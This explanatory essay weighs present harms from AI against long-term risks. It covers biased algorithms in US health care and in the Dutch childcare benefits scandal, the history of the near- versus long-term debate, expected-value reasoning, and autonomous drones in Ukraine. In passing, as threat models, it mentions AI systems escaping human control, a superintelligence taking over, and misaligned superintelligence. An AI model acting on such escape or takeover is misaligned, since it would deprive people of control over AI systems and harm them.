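# Weighing Present Harms from AI against Long-Term Risks: How Ethicists and Policymakers Choose a Time Horizon

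## What does it mean to choose a time horizon for AI ethics?

AI ethics is the study of how artificial intelligence affects people and what its makers, users and regulators owe them. It covers problems ranging from hiring software that marks down women's applications to the possibility that a future AI system escapes human control. Choosing a time horizon means deciding how to divide limited money and staff between harms that are already happening and harms that might be far larger but have not happened and may never happen. Regulators and research funders with fixed budgets have to make this choice, whether or not they acknowledge it.

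The British government has made this choice through its spending. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models, would become the AI Security Institute. It would study the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which Kyle left to other programmes in his department. That October the department, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the four years after, in its *Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030*. A year later HM Treasury, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), announced a further £120 million for the institute and £165 million for biosecurity, alongside £10 million a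 year to study AI's effect on jobs.

The institute also works on present harms such as fraud and cyber-attacks, and spending on bias comes under other budget lines, so these sums don't simply show a preference for the future over the present. Kyle sorted harms by their seriousness and their connection to national security, and those criteria implied a view about time.

### The basic terms

A planning horizon is how far into the future a decision-maker counts consequences when choosing what to do now. It might be a few years for a minister who thinks only of the next election, or many thousands for an engineer siting a nuclear waste store. A near-term harm is one that AI systems already cause or that people expect them to cause within a few years. A long-term risk is a possible harm that depends on more advanced AI, or whose effects last for generations. The term "long-term" is a little misleading,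 because a catastrophe that requires a more capable system than any now in existence counts as a long-term risk even if that system arrives in two years.

People usually compare present harms with long-term risks by their expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives an example. If a language model has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice in a consultation, and the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

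Kasirzadeh points out that people use "risk" to mean at least four things: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its consequence. As a result, they often misunderstand each other. Someone who calls biased sentencing software a bigger risk than human extinction may mean that it is more likely, which hardly anyone would dispute. Someone who thinks extinction is the bigger risk may mean that its expected loss is greater, which can be true even if extinction is unlikely.

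### Three questions inside one word

The term "time horizon" conflates when a harm occurs, how long its effects last, and when the chance to prevent it ends. These can differ widely for the same harm. If a lender's software wrongly refuses mortgages to families in one district this year, the effects may reach grandchildren, who inherit no house. The chance to prevent the refusals was perhaps greatest before the lender bought the software.

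The closing date gets the least attention of the three, but it matters most to anyone deciding what to fund now. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine it for the case in which AI begins to speed up research so much that decades of technical change arrive within a few years. They first consider the objection that only alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend, is worth preparing for, because an aligned superintelligence can help solve the remaining problems and a misaligned one would make them irrelevant. They agree that this holds for some problems. For example, searching by hand for new drug candidates is poor preparation if AI is about to do it far faster, because the later work would far outweigh the earlier work.

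They think waiting won't work for other problems. Some problems will arrive before the AI that could help solve them. Early decisions can also set precedents. Governments are now setting norms and laws on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, and these rules could affect how far countries build up drone armies later. Treaties and new institutions also take years to negotiate. Lastly, some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Two rival powers might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

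The argument about sudden acceleration applies only if that acceleration happens, but the reasoning about precedents and time lags would hold without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last significant agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Such durability can also be harmful, because people who write a rule early, before they understand the technology, may write a bad one.

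### Four dimensions instead of two camps

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are even less precise than the word "horizon". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed the definitions in use and distinguished four measures behind them. They found that a single author would often define the two ends by different measures. One guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, added a third measure, certainty, by contrasting immediate or imminent challenges with longer-term concerns that are "less certain".

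| Dimension | Toward the "near-term" end | Toward the "long-term" end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further into the future |
| Certainty | Fairly well-understood issues | Uncertain, speculative issues |
| Extremity | Effects at any scale | Effects that may be especially large |

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two both concern time, though in different ways, while certainty and extremity are better seen as reasons a researcher might have for picking one problem over another. The usual labels imply that all four move together. They often do, since researchers who look for the largest effects generally have to accept more speculation, but in many cases they don't.

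A current AI system can have long-lasting effects. Algorithmic bias, a systematic error in automated decisions that disadvantages a group of people, is the standard example of a near-term harm. But the University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* argues that bias, combined with unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies, could lock in far more extreme inequality. An advanced system can also have brief effects, and it is hard to say whether these should concern people focused on near-term harms or those focused on long-term risks. For example, if a model well beyond today's appeared in two years, criminals could use it in its first week to shut down hospital computers that engineers would restore within a month.

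Certainty and extremity can also vary separately. A known fault in software that one firm sells to most of a country's hospitals is well understood and has a very wide reach. Little is known about whether talking to a chatbot that imitates a dead relative helps or hurts the bereaved, and for now this probably concerns few people.

Kasirzadeh describes a mixed case with much higher stakes. Most writers on existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, picture a decisive event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions from AI (disinformation, surveillance, economic dislocation) wear down institutions and trust over the years until a moderate shock causes a permanent collapse. On this account, today's social harms can themselves lead to the worst long-term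 outcome, so there is much less reason to treat the two as competing concerns. The hypothesis is weak in that Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much erosion would be too much. It gives a reason to treat some present harms as existential risks, but not yet a way to tell which ones.

Prunkl and Whittlestone object on practical grounds that talk of two camps hides such cases from people who might study them. They describe their own research as covering the medium- and long-term effects of fairly ordinary AI, a topic they chose largely because others had neglected it.

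### How the split arose

The disagreement is nearly as old as the field. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces the "futurist" side to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. Baum traces the "presentist" side to the period after early predictions of human-level AI failed, when most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks and many came to see more ambitious claims as bad for the field's reputation. The success of deep learning in the 2010s and the publication of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 brought the two sides into open conflict. Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that AI far beyond human ability could destroy humanity.

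The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, then leading AI work at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 Splinter interview, *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. His stated reason was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now," although people often quote the remark as a joke about distance, and Ng did speak of hundreds or thousands of years. He was more worried about AI's effect on jobs.

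Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made a separate argument the next year in *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* (2016), a New York Times article. Without disputing anyone's dates, Crawford argued that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", above all discrimination by algorithms that classify people. This is the distraction hypothesis, the empirical claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to its present harms. The claim is still current. *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) reports it from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school.

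In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had a one-question survey sent to 193 fellows of the main American association of AI researchers, asking when we would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the 80 answers: nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni called anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded from these timelines that the experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat.

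The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey never asked about a threat. Russell had taken part and ticked "more than 25 years", though he was among the most prominent people to warn of the danger. Bostrom had expressly denied that his book's argument depended on being "on the threshold of a big breakthrough", and thought that expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's logic would also mean ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change. In a short response, Etzioni apologised for a personal remark about Bostrom but did not address the comparison with climate change.

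So the two sides more or less agreed about the dates but disagreed about whether work done in 2016 could do any good, which is also how Prunkl and Whittlestone read the exchange. A survey of AI researchers discussed on the blog Slate Star Codex shows a similar pattern. Many respondents accepted that badly specified goals could make AI dangerous, but 63% thought working on this now was less valuable or much less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable.

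Whether they were right depends on lead time. If a danger is 30 years off and the remedy takes five, there are 25 years to spare. If the remedy takes 30, work has to start at once. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had argued for early research on this basis, saying that human-level AI was probably more than two decades away but that making it safe would probably take several decades too. This doesn't answer Ng's objection, because having a long time to work doesn't help someone who cannot tell where to begin. Forecast dates have since moved much closer, which weakens the claim that the danger is centuries away but does not by itself show that any particular piece of early work is worth doing.

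By 2018, Baum and others were proposing ways to reconcile the two camps, but the division of labour has persisted. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a 2026 comparison of the two fields' research vocabularies, still finds bias and fairness on one side and catastrophic risk on the other.

### What a weighting has to settle

Anyone who divides a budget between present harms and later ones takes a position on six things, knowingly or not. Five of them fit in a rough formula:

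expected harm averted = p × N × S × D × r

Here p is the probability of the harm, N is the number of people affected, S is the severity of the harm for each person, and D is the discount, a weight below one if later harms count for less. The last term, r, is the share of the expected harm that the money would remove.

Invented figures can show how the comparison depends on its assumptions. Suppose a biased benefits system is certain to harm 50,000 people, and a grant would spare a tenth of them. The grant averts 5,000 harms. Suppose the same grant could instead address a danger that has a 1% probability of harming a billion people, and would reduce that probability by a thousandth of its value. If the harms are equally severe and later harms are not discounted, this use of the grant averts 10,000 harms in expectation, twice as many as spending it on the benefits system. If the reduction is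 only a ten-thousandth, the figure falls to 1,000, and spending the grant on the benefits system averts five times as many. Hardly anyone could tell those two reductions apart in practice. Making the later harm more severe, or discounting it, would also change the comparison.

The formula also rests on a moral assumption, since it adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention two views that conflict with this: that people alive today have a special claim, and that help should go first to the worst off. Someone who holds the second view may choose to work on algorithmic injustice however likely a catastrophe is.

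The sixth consideration is whether delay rules out options, which we can test by repeating the calculation with a later start. If the grant against the distant danger would do as much good in ten years, the funder can deal with the benefits system first and lose little. If a treaty will have fixed the rules by then, r may have dropped to almost nothing. But action on present harms can also come too late. A programme that begins in five years won't help a family that loses its benefits this winter.

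## How much harm do biased data and algorithms do today?

Nobody has a reliable total for the harm that biased data and algorithms do today. Researchers and governments have studied a few systems closely and found harms ranging from a missed place in a health programme to bankruptcy and eviction. Most automated decisions are never studied this closely, so any overall estimate extrapolates from a handful of known cases. Some harm is almost certainly happening, but its severity and the number of people affected are much less clear. People tend to overlook this uncertainty when they compare present harms with long-term risks.

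### How bias enters a decision

Bias can enter an automated decision system at any stage of its making or use. Such a system usually learns from records of past cases. Its makers choose the records and what the system should predict, and the system finds patterns that connect the two. An organisation then uses the predictions to decide whom to help or check, and the results often become records that the system learns from next.

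The records a system learns from may not resemble the people it will judge. A system that has seen few examples of a group generally makes more mistakes about it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, Science, 2019) gives the example of facial recognition, which does worse on the faces of women and Black people even as police forces use it more.

Developers also need a target variable, the item in the data that stands for what they want to know. An employer who wants to find good workers may only have records of who got promoted. If managers used to pass over women for promotion, a system that predicts promotion accurately will learn to pass over them too.

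Bias can grow when a model learns from earlier decisions. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 benefit applications, and in each group 50 applications contain a serious error and another 100 lack only a signature. If officials distrust one group and reject its unsigned forms too, they will record 150 wrong applications for that group and 50 for the other. A model trained on those records will rate the distrusted group as three times as risky, which will lead officials to check it again. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, describes a similar loop in the Dutch tax authority. The authority kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, selected their cases for manual checks, and used data from the list to train its risk models. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

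An organisation can misuse a prediction or label that is harmless in itself. Dutch caseworkers used a box marked "1x1" to show that a case needed a further look. According to Enbergs and colleagues, staff at the national debt collection centre had been told the wrong meaning and took the box as proof of fraud, so people lost their right to a personal payment plan.

### The health-care algorithm that predicted costs

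US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, hospitals and insurers use software to find the patients who would benefit most. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained one widely used tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the data behind the scores and records of the patients' later health. Companies usually keep such details secret, so outsiders can rarely see why a disparity arises.

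The software did not use race as an input. It predicted what each patient would cost in the following year, and by that measure it was fair. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the hospital used the forecast as a measure of need, and Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the likely reasons include trouble getting to a clinic, low trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat them. Because Black patients received less care and therefore cost less, the software rated them as needing less help than White patients who were equally sick.

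Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. To estimate how this disparity affected access, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

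The sample covers about 100,000 patient-years at one hospital over three years, so the top 3% amounts to about 3,000 automatic qualifications. The correction would have given roughly 860 of them to different people. We can't infer from this how many patients became sicker or died as a result, because only 1.3% of the sample enrolled and the study did not follow those who missed out. Such tools score 200 million people each year, but that figure is not a count of people harmed.

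Human oversight did little to correct the bias. Doctors could enrol patients with lower scores, but 19.2% of those who joined were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen patients at random within each band of scores. Based on the researchers' test, chance could easily explain the difference.

Changing what the software predicted did much more. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions in the same way but with different targets. When they predicted cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black, and when they predicted chronic illness, 26.7% was. The illness version was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost version. If the aim is to help sick people, that is a modest loss for nearly doubling the Black share of the group. A funder would care about this because the harm,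 whatever its size, was cheap to reduce once somebody had found it, which means that r was large in the formula from the previous section.

The algorithm accurately predicted the cost of care, as its makers had intended. But spending was already unequal, and the people who chose cost as the target carried that inequality into decisions about care.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known government case did far more visible damage, and people disagree much more about how much of it an algorithm caused. The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for some low-income families, and settles the exact amount later. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority ran a risk model every month to flag new or changed applications for childcare and rent benefits that seemed likely to contain mistakes. Officials then checked these by hand.

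The model for childcare benefits factored in whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related breaches. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said an algorithm had been used to process personal data illegally and that this had breached parents' right to equal treatment.

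The way officials applied the law turned a check into a disaster. If a parent had left out a document or failed to pay a small part of their own contribution, officials could treat the whole claim as invalid and demand all the money back. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes debts that easily reached tens of thousands of euros. Parents whom officials had marked as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000 automatically received a second label, for deliberate intent or gross negligence, which nobody verified and which barred them from repaying in instalments. Families lost their homes, fell ill and broke up, and those with low incomes or an immigrant background suffered disproportionately.

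Compensating the victims has been slow and very expensive. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament, puts the number of recognised victims at 43,753 at the end of 2025. Each gets at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. By then the recovery operation had cost €6.9 billion, roughly 2,500 times the fine, and the government had budgeted a total of €11.3 billion. Courts had set the recovery agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them. The government hopes to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027.

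Even the number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The state secretary rejected this in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), arguing that the surviving postal records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how parents replied. Settling the matter would require assessing every parent again, which the state secretary refuses to do because it would cause them great distress. That may well be the right decision, but the victim count in one of the most thoroughly investigated cases of algorithmic harm could therefore be wrong by nearly half.

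### How much of it was the algorithm's fault?

Amnesty International believes biased algorithms do a great deal of harm. In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), it argues that "racial and ethnic discrimination was central to the design" of the system. The government has put more of the blame on the rules. In the Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021), the state secretary then in charge said that the model only selected applications and that staff always made the decision. Separate investigations into parents at suspect childcare providers did not use the model.

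The figures mostly support the government's account. Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits office, counted nearly 93,000 applications that the model had selected, from just over 80,000 people (*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, 2024). About 5,500 of these people were recognised as victims, roughly one in eight of the total of 43,753. The true share is probably higher, because the 5,500 comes from an analysis published in January 2024 and officials kept recognising victims for almost two more years. But even if the share were twice as high, three-quarters of the victims would have come to officials' attention in some other way.

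The office also compared 1,200 applications that the model had picked with 1,200 from other kinds of check, and found no sign that staff had treated the first group more harshly. They had made 140 phone calls about cases in the first group and 83 about cases in the second. This evidence is useful but fairly narrow, because the office deliberately did not ask whether the model had picked the right people. One of the two comparison groups also turned out to be unsuitable. An earlier official analysis had found that the people the model picked were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. Even if every check was equally harsh, a model that sent such people to be checked more often exposed them to more harm.

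It is also unclear how many people the model harmed beyond the recognised victims. Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the applications the model selected, or around 60,000. Some of those decisions were surely right. But about 67,000 of the selected applications were for rent benefit, while the compensation scheme is for childcare benefit, so many people whose benefit was wrongly cut or stopped would not have qualified for compensation.

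On this evidence, the model determined who was checked in a minority of the known cases, while the rules determined how much damage a check could do. Scrapping the model in 2014 would have spared some families, probably several thousand, but relaxing the rules would have spared most of the affected families, however officials chose whom to check. A budget for AI ethics would therefore have prevented less harm than the scandal's reputation suggests, unless it also paid for someone to review the legal rules.

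### Hiring and the tools in use now

Hiring software raises similar questions, but outsiders have far less information about it. They can run an audit, for instance by submitting identical CVs under different names and comparing the scores, and this works on language models as well as on older software. As Obermeyer and colleagues point out, researchers can use such studies to document a disparity but have trouble explaining it. A gap in scores is also not enough to work out how many people missed out on a job, which depends on how many employers use the tool, where they set the cut-off and whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications.

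Lawsuits can force companies to hand over the sort of internal data that made the health-care study possible. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black American over 40, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, after more than 100 rejections. Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates.

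Data can also harm people before any decision follows from it. The Dutch risk model's first training examples, in 2013, included cases from a register of fraud signals, so a person's presence in that register could affect how the state judged others who resembled them. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), reported that another of the tax authority's tools, RAM, had unlawfully processed sensitive personal data, including criminal records, and had distinguished between people by nationality without any known justification. Users could freely export the data, and nothing protected the copies. None of this proves that a particular taxpayer paid more or lost anything, so people who count only financial losses will give it no weight. It is hard to say how such a breach should weigh against a wrongful debt of €20,000.

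### What the counts leave out

Public databases of AI incidents can show what kinds of failure occur, in which sectors, and when the public hears of them, but their entries cannot be added up into a number of people harmed. *Dutch Families Wrongfully Accused of Tax Fraud Due to Discriminatory Algorithm*, number 101 in the AI Incident Database, covers a whole scandal with tens of thousands of victims, and a single wrongful arrest could also be one entry. The databases also give no rate of failure, because nobody records how many decisions went well. A rise in entries may only mean that journalists have become more interested.

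Estimates of harm also depend on somebody noticing it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the tax authority avoided oversight of RAM for years by not reporting it to its supervisors. Researchers discovered the bias in the health-care software only because they had unusual access, and a patient who never received a call from a nurse had no reason to suspect an algorithm. Complaints are a poor substitute for this kind of scrutiny. The 93,000 applications that the Dutch model selected led to only 3,700 formal objections and 334 appeals, but Amnesty reports that parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

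The compensation scheme gives some idea of how large the gap can be even when a government is looking for victims. Of the parents it eventually recognised, 14,805, or about a third, had failed the quick first test and qualified only after a full assessment. If NRC is right, the full assessments also accepted some parents who were not victims, so critics who say that harms go uncounted have a good case for wide error bars but a weaker one for raising the estimate.

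Harms from current algorithms may grow over time. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the resulting injustices could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality, and the Dutch case suggests how. A debt can lead to an eviction and the eviction to a lost job, leaving the family with less to live on when the next demand for payment arrives. By June 2021 the government had compensated about 70,000 children. Five years later the state secretary was still dealing with the student loans of young people from affected families, and expected the total number of claims for additional damage to reach about 26,000. Under the original procedure, the queue for these claims would have taken another ten to twenty years to clear.

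So a count of wrongful decisions in a single year probably understates the severity of the harm. To estimate by how much, researchers would have to follow affected children into adulthood and compare their schooling, income and health with those of children from similar families that the tax authority did not pursue. The total harm could be much larger than the initial harm for a family that lost its home, and about the same for a family that repaid a few hundred euros.

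### Did early warnings keep the harm down?

Some ethicists accept that machine learning has so far caused less discrimination than the research literature might have led people to fear, and they give researchers much of the credit. Researchers showed early on that carelessly built systems would be biased, proposed remedies, and argued against using systems that nobody could fix. On this view, the harm has been modest because of the warnings, so it does not show that the worry was overblown. The argument also matters for the choice of time horizon, because it treats algorithmic bias as a case in which anticipating harm worked, and people worried about long-term risks recommend the same kind of anticipation.

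Warnings may plausibly have kept the harm modest, but there are other possible explanations. Organisations may have adopted these systems slowly, the early fears may have been too high, or much of the harm may have gone uncounted. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need records of systems that developers found to be biased and then repaired or dropped, with the size of the bias before and after. A comparison between similar organisations would be even better. If hospitals that learned of the cost problem early ended up with smaller racial gaps than hospitals that bought the same software and heard nothing, we could credit the warnings.

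The two cases offer only limited support. Obermeyer and colleagues published when the software was already in use across the country, so their warning came too late to prevent the harm they had measured, though it could reduce later harm. In the Netherlands, four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, but officials kept applying the strict rules until October 2019. These cases show that warnings can fail, but they are little help in estimating how often warnings work, because problems that developers fix before launch don't become scandals.

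There is some direct evidence on whether organisations now do the checking that the argument relies on. In August 2025, five years after the Dutch tax authority permanently shut down its risk model, the regulator wrote to the responsible minister again. The letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), urgently asked the tax authority to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools against European data protection law.

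## Are autonomous weapons a present harm or a long-term risk?

Autonomous weapons are both a present harm and a long-term risk. If two reports from the war in Ukraine are right, they have killed a handful of people so far. They could one day kill many more. People also use the term "killer robots" for both distant and current concerns. Andrew Ng's 2015 interview about evil AI was titled "The case against killer robots", while the Stop Killer Robots campaign uses the phrase for weapons that armies are already developing.

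The International Committee of the Red Cross treats autonomous weapons as a present problem, calling them "no longer a distant threat" in its briefing *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) instead compare them with nuclear and biological weapons, as a danger that societies should limit while they still can. They worry about wars that move too fast for anyone to oversee, not "the fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity".

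These writers are discussing partly different technologies. The ICRC means drones that pick their own targets, while Kritski and Almeida also include software that helps run a war.

### Degrees of autonomy

Weapons differ in how much of the decision to attack they leave to a person. The last three rows of this table follow definitions the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. The examples in those rows come from *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz.

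| Degree | Who picks the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target suggestion | Software proposes targets and a person decides on each attack | Software that ranks possible targets for an officer |
| Semi-autonomous | A person picks the target and the weapon steers itself there | AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile |
| Supervised | The weapon picks targets and fires, but a person can stop it | Ship defences in automatic mode, against incoming missiles |
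| Autonomous | The weapon picks and attacks targets with no further human decision | Harpy, an Israeli missile that circles until it detects a certain type of radar |

The category of autonomous weapons has no clear boundaries. Horowitz points out that if a homing munition "selects" its target, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that governments have not agreed on a definition for international talks, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people debating the subject routinely mix up the categories.

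Horowitz also sorts the weapons by how much of a war they control. A munition such as Harpy makes one attack. A platform, such as a ship or aircraft, could choose and fire at many targets in turn. An operational system would plan a campaign and direct other forces, human or robotic. Most of the ethical objections are much weaker for a munition than for an operational system, so it is hard to judge "autonomous weapons" as a single category.

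### What armies have used so far

Militaries have openly used some autonomous functions for decades. More than two dozen have ship or base defences with an automatic mode, which an operator switches on when missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle. Hardly anyone objects to these systems, since they fire at missiles and aircraft close to the ship or base they protect.

Evidence that autonomous weapons have killed people is recent and thin. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone to the station and that its software chose a target during the last stretch of the flight. Ukrainian specialists based this on wreckage from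 such drones, in which they found no antennas for remote control but did find a small computer whose unencrypted data included code listing the kinds of object to attack. The software in the Zaporizhzhia drone was reportedly searching for propane tanks.

That is fairly good physical evidence, although it comes from one side in a war. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted "without a human in the loop". But people had chosen the petrol station. Under the American definition, a weapon meant to attack a specific group of targets that an operator has selected is only semi-autonomous, and a lawyer could argue that the tanks at one station are such a group.

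The drone also missed the tanks. It failed to fly around a building and blew up nearby, so the deaths are not an example of software mistaking a civilian for a soldier. A human pilot might have avoided the building, or hit the tanks and killed more people.

The other report concerns a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, which became public only in June 2026. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they attacked any target they found in a set area. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, human-piloted drones then inspected the area and found what Kokhanovskyy's side believed were the victims, "a couple of soldiers, one truck."

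This account relies on the word of a man who sells drones, and nobody saw the drones kill anyone. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) therefore qualifies its discussion of the test with "if confirmed". InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the reporting, adds that it was a single trial. It also reports that a Ukrainian commander said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

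Official bodies have been cautious but not always consistent. In a June 2026 briefing, the ICRC described autonomous weapons as "already a reality". Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), published the day after the New York Times investigation, said that neither the United Nations nor the ICRC had confirmed the weapons' use on the battlefield. Different definitions may explain the inconsistency, because the ICRC's is broad enough to include Harpy.

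The two reports add up to about five deaths. The real figure may be higher, since investigators need wreckage with a readable computer and armies have reasons not to disclose such deaths. Still, the Dutch benefits scandal alone has more than 43,000 recognised victims. A ranking of AI harms based only on the number of people already hurt would put autonomous weapons near the bottom.

### Which objections apply now, and which later

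Some objections apply as soon as an army uses one such weapon. The software may attack the wrong person, or someone it would be wrong to kill, such as a soldier who is putting down a rifle. Horowitz writes that a human soldier might notice this and hold fire, while a robot would carry out its order. The danger is clearest in the reported "Terminator mode", in which the software attacks anything in an area, including any medic or farmer there.

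The other immediate objection is that responsibility is unclear. Horowitz imagines a robot soldier that clears a building of suspected insurgents and kills unarmed people. The programmer may never have thought of this situation, and the commander may have had no reasonable way to predict it. One remedy is to hold commanders liable anyway, as armies generally do when a commander's unit commits crimes. Commanders would then have a strong reason to use only weapons they trusted, but some would take the blame for malfunctions that were not their fault. Ordinary weapons raise this problem too. After an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, nobody was personally accountable.

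The gap in responsibility looks small for the weapons in use today. Somebody decided to send an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and that decision is open to the same legal scrutiny as an order to shell the station. The gap would widen with weapons that search for targets for days over a large area, so this objection, supposedly about a present harm, will matter more later.

Cheap weapons have begun to spread, though the process will take years. The computer in the Russian drones was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian robotics part that costs several hundred dollars. Nvidia denies selling it in Russia and says it cannot track units that resellers pass on. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same part in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after Western countries had restricted exports. If a state under heavy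 sanctions can get the hardware, armed groups and criminals probably can too, and the ICRC expects them to.

Leaders might also go to war more readily if machines take the risks. People had the same fear about artillery and piloted aircraft, and the evidence so far is indirect. Horowitz cites research that drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress at rates similar to pilots in the cockpit, which suggests that distance does not make killing easy for them. But this is weak evidence about how leaders would decide if their own soldiers were not at risk. In Ukraine, the demand for armed robots comes from the defending side. According to the Associated Press, ground robots there have mostly carried supplies and evacuated people, but the government wants more armed ones to relieve its outnumbered infantry.

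Escalation between machines would require both sides to have many autonomous weapons. Horowitz compares it with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to each other and share prices plunged. Similarly, one country's system would respond to a movement by another's, and the exchange could grow before either government understood what had started it. Nobody can say when this will become possible. Two armies already at war could reach that point within a few years, so it counts as a long-term risk mainly because it depends on wider deployment and more capable systems.

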